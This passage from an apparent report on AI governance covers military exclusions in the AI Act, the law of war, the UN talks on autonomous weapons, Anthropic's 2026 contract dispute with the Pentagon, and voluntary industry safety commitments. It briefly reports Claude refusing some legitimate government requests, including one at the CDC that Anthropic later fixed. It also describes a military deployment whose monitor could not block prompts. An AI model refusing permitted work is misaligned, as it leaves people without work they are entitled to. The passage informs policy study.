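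Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency triage, so from December 2027 the software company will have the duties of a high-risk provider and the hospital will have those of a deployer. None of these duties applies to the targeting tool, although a wrong ranking by that tool could kill more people. If the army used the hospital's triage tool on wounded soldiers in a war, that use would probably be outside the Act too.

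The laboratory keeps its own duties because the Act's exclusion refers to AI *systems*, and the laboratory has placed a general-purpose *model* on the market for civilian customers. Under the Code of Practice, for example, it would still check whether the model could help with cyberattacks, an ability the ministry might want.

But these duties concern the model in general and don't require anyone to check whether it is accurate enough to choose targets. A ministry that discovers a serious fault has no duty under the Act to tell the laboratory, so the laboratory may not know there is an incident to report.

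The law is less clear if the laboratory retrains a copy for the ministry alone and installs it on the ministry's servers. The model rules arguably still apply to this copy, because the exclusion mentions only systems. One could also argue that it makes little sense to exempt a military system and regulate the model inside it. A regulator seems unlikely to enforce the model rules against a defence ministry's supplier in this case, but the wording does not rule it out.

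Under California's law, by contrast, the laboratory's assessments of catastrophic risk would have to cover the French ministry's use, because the ministry isn't part of the US federal government. The assessments wouldn't have to cover lawful use by the Pentagon. Any further limits on what either customer may do with the model would have to come from the contract.

### Why the exclusions exist

Each exclusion has a legal basis. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act's recitals state that international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its scope, so the convention's drafters had little choice but to exclude it. US states generally can't regulate the federal government's operations.

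The reasons are also political, because governments don't want to reveal what their weapons can do or accept limits that their rivals might ignore. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). He added that fast Russian and Chinese progress made it more urgent to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

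The main objection to the security exclusions is that "national security" can be interpreted broadly, and the government that benefits from an exclusion usually decides what falls under it. EU courts have some control over this. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. However, that ruling relied partly on the duties of private companies, while the AI Act's exclusion applies whatever type of entity carries out the work, so the ruling may be less useful for challenging a contractor's AI system.

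The EU's preference for international law is reasonable only if that law is specific enough to regulate military AI. Most of it dates from long before modern AI, and states disagree about whether that matters.

### What applies to military AI instead

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it demands | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | All sides in an armed conflict | Attack only military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions | The armed forces themselves, and sometimes courts afterwards |
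| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | States that have ratified the protocol | Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful | The state that wants the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Human judgment over the use of force, testing and senior approval | Senior officials, with reports to Congress |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a promise | Legal reviews, testing, training and senior oversight | No outside body |
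| REAIM's *Pathways to Action* | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a promise | Twenty principles on responsible use | No outside body |

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. A commander who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call the attack off if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties belong to people, so a commander can't pass them on to software. But they are hard to enforce when software was involved, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an officer who honestly relied on a wrong output may not have committed one. The state can still be responsible for the unlawful attack.

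Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions is one of the few rules that apply to military AI before anyone uses it. It requires a state to review a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the Defense Department reviews weapons under its own policy. A single review suits a missile better than a model that engineers retrain every month, so Kwon and Casper's criticism of civilian laws, that they require checks of a changing system at fixed points, also applies here.

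**Directive 3000.09**, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, is the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

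Under the 2023 version, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice unless it falls under an exemption:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

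The exemptions include weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, such as a salvo of missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive binds the department's own staff. A victim of an autonomous weapon can't sue under it, and a secretary of defense can rewrite it without asking Congress. But Congress requires the department to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

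The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or any system that isn't a weapon. An autonomous hacking agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face therefore wouldn't need the senior review, and neither would a program that only recommends targets.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies to decision-support and intelligence systems as well as weapons. The United States proposed it in February 2023, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. China and Russia had not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train staff not to trust a system too readily, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't have to show that they have kept these promises. An early version also called for human control over decisions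 to use nuclear weapons, but the final version does not.

### The REAIM summits

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Each has ended with a non-binding document, and the most powerful states have gradually stopped endorsing them.

| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
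| The Hague, 2023 | *Call to Action* | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | *Blueprint for Action* | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | *Pathways to Action* | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. Eighty-five states attended the third summit, in February 2026. The later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not Russia, India or Israel.

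The states that endorsed the 2026 document affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. They also encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and operator training. They would share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", a condition each government interprets for itself.

The fall in support has at least three possible explanations. One is a loss of interest, and RSIS thinks some momentum disappeared when the summit slipped from 2025 to 2026. Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, which would mean the earlier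 documents had more support partly because their policies were less concrete.

According to RSIS, even the 2026 text included only two of the five core recommendations that an expert commission had made to the summit, those on ethical and legal principles and on human responsibility. It omitted a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The last omission is unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks.

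### UNIDIR's consultations

UNIDIR published Afina's study of the REAIM process, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, in February 2026. It summarizes five regional consultations held in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. State representatives discussed their policies, their views of the first two summits and their hopes for the third. Companies, academics and civil-society groups joined parts of the programme.

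Participants wanted REAIM to continue but to do different work. They asked for a clear strategy, practical guidance, shared examples of good practice and more effort to bring in states that had stayed away. Many governments preferred to hold talks between states at the UN and didn't want REAIM to duplicate them. This fits RSIS's suggestion that a fourth summit should focus on carrying out principles instead of writing another document. After A Coruña, it was unclear whether a fourth summit would happen.

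Priorities differed by region. African states worried especially about armed groups getting AI, while several states in West Asia and the Middle East worried about its effect on nuclear stability. Many in Latin America wanted international talks to concentrate on risks, and some objected to treating greater lethality as an "opportunity". Participants also couldn't fully agree on what counts as military. In some Latin American countries, the armed forces build airports and help after disasters, and armies everywhere use ordinary office software. The word "exclusively" in the AI Act raises the same difficulty.

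Each consultation also included a tabletop exercise built around a fictional scenario. In the procurement part, participants decided which requirements and assurances mattered most when an army buys AI. UNIDIR collected their priorities for three products so that it could compare regions:

- an AI system for electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy signals
- a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance and reconnaissance
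- a decision-support system

The exercise showed participants how much depends on choices made before a system reaches the battlefield. Afina singles out design, the user interface, procurement guidelines and documentation as factors in whether anyone can later be held accountable. For instance, an interface that displays only a recommendation gives an officer less to question than one that also displays the evidence and the uncertainty. If the contract didn't require logs, investigators may have nothing to examine after a mistake.

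The study is better evidence of what governments want than of what armies do. States described their own progress, and South Korea and Spain, which hosted the last two summits, paid for the study. Participants in the exercise could also favor better assurance without weighing it against price and delay, as a real buyer must. Still, their emphasis on industry is convincing, because companies choose the data, run many of the tests and maintain the systems after delivery. Governments that buy technology from abroad also told UNIDIR that they often lack the capacity to procure it responsibly.

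### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair developed a draft called the "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number had passed 70 a year later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

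The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious opportunity to pursue binding rules on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement or open to one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

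*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies reported much the same result. On Thursday evening the draft still contained the word "negotiate", with "consider and formulate" as an alternative. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, supporters had given up "protocol" and offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected that too. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

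The experts will develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Members will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any member can block a binding protocol.

The argument about verbs stems from a disagreement about whether new law is needed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia considers existing humanitarian law sufficient and that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions.

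Russia is right that an autonomous weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful to use in a town. But existing law doesn't specify how reliable the weapon must be, how long it may operate alone, or whether it may target people at all, so two states could review the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. A protocol could settle some of these questions before the drone is used.

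The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, describing a "glass half full or half empty". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate. The experts' new task is slightly more ambitious than the old one because they must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. The task places no duty on anyone who builds or uses an autonomous weapon before 2028, and may not do so even then.

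Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Governments that couldn't get what they wanted in its consensus process have negotiated outside it before, agreeing to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set strong rules soon, but it would probably not bind the states that build the most advanced weapons. It might still influence them if their allies refused to buy or host such weapons.

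### Targeting advice, intelligence and planning

The Geneva talks concern weapons that, in the definition used by ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Much military AI instead reads intercepted messages, compares satellite images, drafts plans or proposes targets, and a person then decides. General models are well suited to this work because much of it involves text and images.

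Suppose a program proposes 300 targets during an officer's ten-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If the officer approves nearly all of them, the results may differ little from those of an autonomous weapon. But a protocol on autonomous weapons might not cover the program, because a human intervenes every time.

The risk here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. Participants in UNIDIR's consultations wanted clear procedures for dealing with it whenever a decision rests wholly or partly on AI. They also said that a system that analyses a lot of data quickly could help a commander estimate civilian harm, and that image recognition could help tell military objects from civilian ones. Afina notes that these benefits depend on whether the system reliably helps people comply with the law, which is a harder test than technical reliability.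 For example, a program could recognise trucks correctly 99 percent of the time without being able to distinguish the ones carrying refugees.

Humanitarian law does apply to the final attack. The officer must do what is feasible to verify the target, and two minutes might not be enough if more time is available. It is less certain whether Article 36 requires a review of the program. A tool for choosing targets could count as a "means or method of warfare", but a government could classify it as office software.

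Specific rules cover intelligence work less directly. For example, a general model might mistranslate a phone call in March, and an analyst might enter the result in a database. In June, another program might use the entry to propose a target, and an officer who has never reviewed the call might approve it. The law of war applies most clearly to the officer's decision in June, when the mistake is hardest to find. The AI Act doesn't apply to the March translation if the intelligence service used the system only for security purposes, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply because the translation model isn't a weapon.

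The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents do cover such systems, but they are voluntary. A separate UN process also covers them. RSIS reports that the General Assembly passed resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, both sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, and that the second called for a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva.

Procurement may offer more practical control for now. A defence ministry can refuse to buy a translation model unless the supplier provides error rates for the relevant dialect, keeps the original recording attached to every translation and logs who relied on it. These are ordinary terms for a large customer, and they would have let the officer in June trace the target back to the phone call. But the ministry writes the requirements, judges whether the product meets them and uses it, so the checks are only as strict as the ministry wants.

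## Contract terms as a limit on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's contract can restrict military use where the law doesn't. Anthropic's terms for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both bans. When Anthropic refused, the department excluded Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Two federal courts then reached opposite results under different laws.

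### What the contract allowed

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes the terms. They were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two bans applied throughout. The department had not previously treated the bans as a security problem, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

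The ban on autonomous warfare was narrow. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals court ruling in the other lawsuit, gives the example of Claude identifying a military target, determining that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launching the weapon, all without a human. The ban would probably have allowed a program that only proposes targets to an officer, even if the officer approved nearly all of them.

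Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a technical reason for this ban, saying Claude wasn't reliable enough for decisions where a mistake could be so grave. His argument about surveillance was partly legal. He wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of phone-location records from a data broker, then could use a model to turn them into a profile of each person's movements. A contract that allowed every lawful use might allow this.

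### What the department demanded

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

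Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too risky to use and too important to do without.

The department also said it didn't want to do what Anthropic had banned. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The disagreement was over who should decide. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that it, not a private company, must judge what its AI tools can safely do.

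Parnell's assurance was weaker than a contractual ban, because what counts as lawful can change. Hegseth could, for example, rewrite Directive 3000.09 himself.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban.

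### What Anthropic could see and control

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. It runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. It also makes customers agree to a usage policy.

Claude Gov had less protection. Its monitor gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company also couldn't read the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was on the department's systems. The federal court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

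Training would have been a poor substitute for monitoring. If a soldier's software uses a model to check whether the vehicle in a photograph is a tank, the model may have no information about whether an officer will review the answer or a missile will launch because of it.

Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from the department, a contractor or the press. It could then have complained, gone to court or stopped supplying new models, but the installed copy would have kept working.

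A supplier that can't monitor its customer has to ask questions to find out whether the customer is keeping to the contract, but in one episode the Pentagon treated a question as evidence that the supplier was a risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working.

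Anthropic has more influence over the next model than over an installed one. It can't update Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. It decides what that replacement will refuse to do. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations.

The government's argument came to depend on these replacements. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Lin was not persuaded, because many other suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in an update. The appeals court reasoned that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and needs new models, so it took the risk more seriously.

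### Two laws and two rulings

The department used two laws that let it exclude a supplier to protect national security. Congress wrote both to deal with threats such as sabotaged equipment.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
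| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which alone can review these exclusions |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

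Lin ruled that § 3252 is about covert acts, so a company that openly refuses a contract term is not a supply chain risk under that law. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, although Congress requires one. On 4 March, two days after the date on his assessment, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

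In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, he accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The phrase "any person" does support a broad reading. But many software suppliers decide what their products will and won't do, so the majority's interpretation could let the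 department treat an ordinary product restriction it dislikes as a supply chain risk.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin found that it had, in violation of the First Amendment, and cited Michael's complaint that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces in part, relies on timing instead. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the department acted only once the company had finally rejected the contract term.

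The timing is weaker evidence than the majority suggests, because the department had also worked under the two bans for about two years. Amodei made his final refusal in a public statement, so the dates can't show whether the refusal or the publicity provoked the response. Michael's written complaints about the press are more direct evidence. They support Lin's view that publicity played a part, but they don't show that the department would have kept Claude if Anthropic had refused privately.

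### Where the dispute stands

Lin's ruling removed the § 3252 designation and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but it did not require anyone to buy Claude. The § 4713 exclusion remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products in work for the department (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

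This is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Even before Lin's final ruling, the Justice Department had said that the § 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision on the request as of early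 December.

A win for Anthropic might come too late to restore much of its classified business. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April because it didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department used the following months to switch suppliers. By September, 90 percent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials expected to finish the move within weeks and were already deploying frontier models adapted for military use.

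Even so, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling.

### What the rivals accepted

Other laboratories had already relaxed their policies on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military and warfare uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. Google had pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. It deleted that pledge in February 2025, along with another against surveillance that violates international norms.

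These policies were easier to change than a contract, because each company could rewrite its own without anyone else's consent. They also didn't necessarily govern classified work, for which a company could negotiate separate terms, as Anthropic had.

Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026. Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which allowed all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently. OpenAI's published weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

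If the department had loosened its policy on autonomous weapons, OpenAI's clause would have loosened with it, but Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same. OpenAI's clause may already allow some uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited, because the current policy permits some autonomous weapons.

OpenAI did negotiate more technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared employees involved. In a staff memo leaked to The Information, Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his company's place, and outsiders can't inspect how the safeguards work on classified networks. If the safeguards work as OpenAI described, though, OpenAI can interfere with a deployed model more easily than Anthropic could, which makes it harder to believe that technical control was the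 department's main concern.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His democratic argument is serious, because voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board. An army that buys from ten suppliers also can't easily plan an operation around ten sets of moral rules. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

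"Veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power, because the company couldn't switch Claude off and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department did have some practical grounds for concern. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If he was right, that would be a bad arrangement for a unit under attack. The D.C. Circuit also noted that Claude had refused some government users' requests. At least one refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

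These concerns are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but much weaker reasons to punish Anthropic's civilian business. Anthropic's refusal also did not override a decision by Congress, which could still have legislated on either use.

The opposing argument is that a supplier may refuse to sell for a dangerous use even if the law doesn't clearly forbid it. Anthropic knew how its models failed, and its two bans were more specific than most of the rules that otherwise apply. Former military service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

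But the bans covered only Claude. Anthropic couldn't check whether the department obeyed them, and the department replaced most of its classified uses of Claude in about six months. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal stopped the department from doing anything it wanted to do with AI. The dispute may have contributed to OpenAI's extra clause on surveillance, which OpenAI added during the public argument over the two companies' terms.

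Refusing has also become more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the original measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that sold mainly to the military might not survive an exclusion. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If the majority's ruling stands, a supplier can still write limits into its terms, but the department can put heavy pressure on it to remove them.

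Congress could write the same two bans into law. They would then apply to every supplier's model and any model the department built itself, and a secretary couldn't remove them by changing suppliers. Someone with access to classified systems would still have to check that the department obeyed them.

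## Promises to governments, from the White House in 2023 to the accord of 2026

Anthropic's two bans were contract terms, so the company could have gone to court over them. AI companies have also made governments safety promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. The main ones are the commitments that the Biden White House collected in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the accord that President Trump signed with six companies in September 2026. They differ in which models they cover, what a company has to do, and who checks whether it does.

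### The eight promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models (try deliberately to make them misbehave), with help from outsiders, for risks such as biological weapons and hacking
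2. share information about dangerous abilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and each other
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do, and how safe they are
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
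8. help solve major problems, such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI

In July 2023, a scope clause limited the promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. The promises to test and report on models therefore didn't apply to any model that people could already use. They also didn't require a company to test a new model that was better than its last one but worse than GPT-4.

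In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This was sensible because several of the new signatories might never have built anything stronger than GPT-4. The clause still did not cover models weaker than a company's own best, even if the company published their weights.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. It is hard to tell whether that has happened, because laws such as SB 53 cover some of the eight subjects, including public reporting, but not others, such as rewards for finding flaws. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not cancel the promises.

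### Scoring the evidence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise about model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

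For each company and indicator, they searched documents the company had published by the end of 2024, using a language model to help find more. The company got one point if the documents were enough to show it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. This produced 480 scores.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). The top six, each with at least 60 percent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For six of the eight promises, at least one company got full marks, so it was usually possible to document compliance.

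Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about eight of the 15 available points.

These figures are based only on public evidence, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. It might have good reason not to publish, because details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues point out that only the sixth promise committed companies to publish anything. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own, so they have less to protect. The scoring can also be too generous, since a company that describes a security programme convincingly gets the point whether or not the programme works.

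The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises, because it had no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. Its automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could have earned points for work it had already finished. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, but they included the largest developers and had more time to produce evidence before the cut-off. The first seven had about 17 months, while Apple had five.

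The study does establish that the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises. More than a year after most companies signed, a diligent outsider could confirm only about half of what the average company had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, stating what they did about each part of it. Companies could also state in the report which practices were new.

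### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories were much more international than the White House group. They included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the main American developers.

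The companies endorsed most of the 2023 promises again as existing good practice. They also agreed to a new procedure for severe risks:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain the choice.
3. Describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds.
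4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold.

Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. This is the strictest promise in any of the three rounds, since it could end a training run. But as with the EU's Code of Practice, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework containing all this by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind had done so a few days before the Seoul summit. Naver and Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, followed in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs around the time of the Paris summit.

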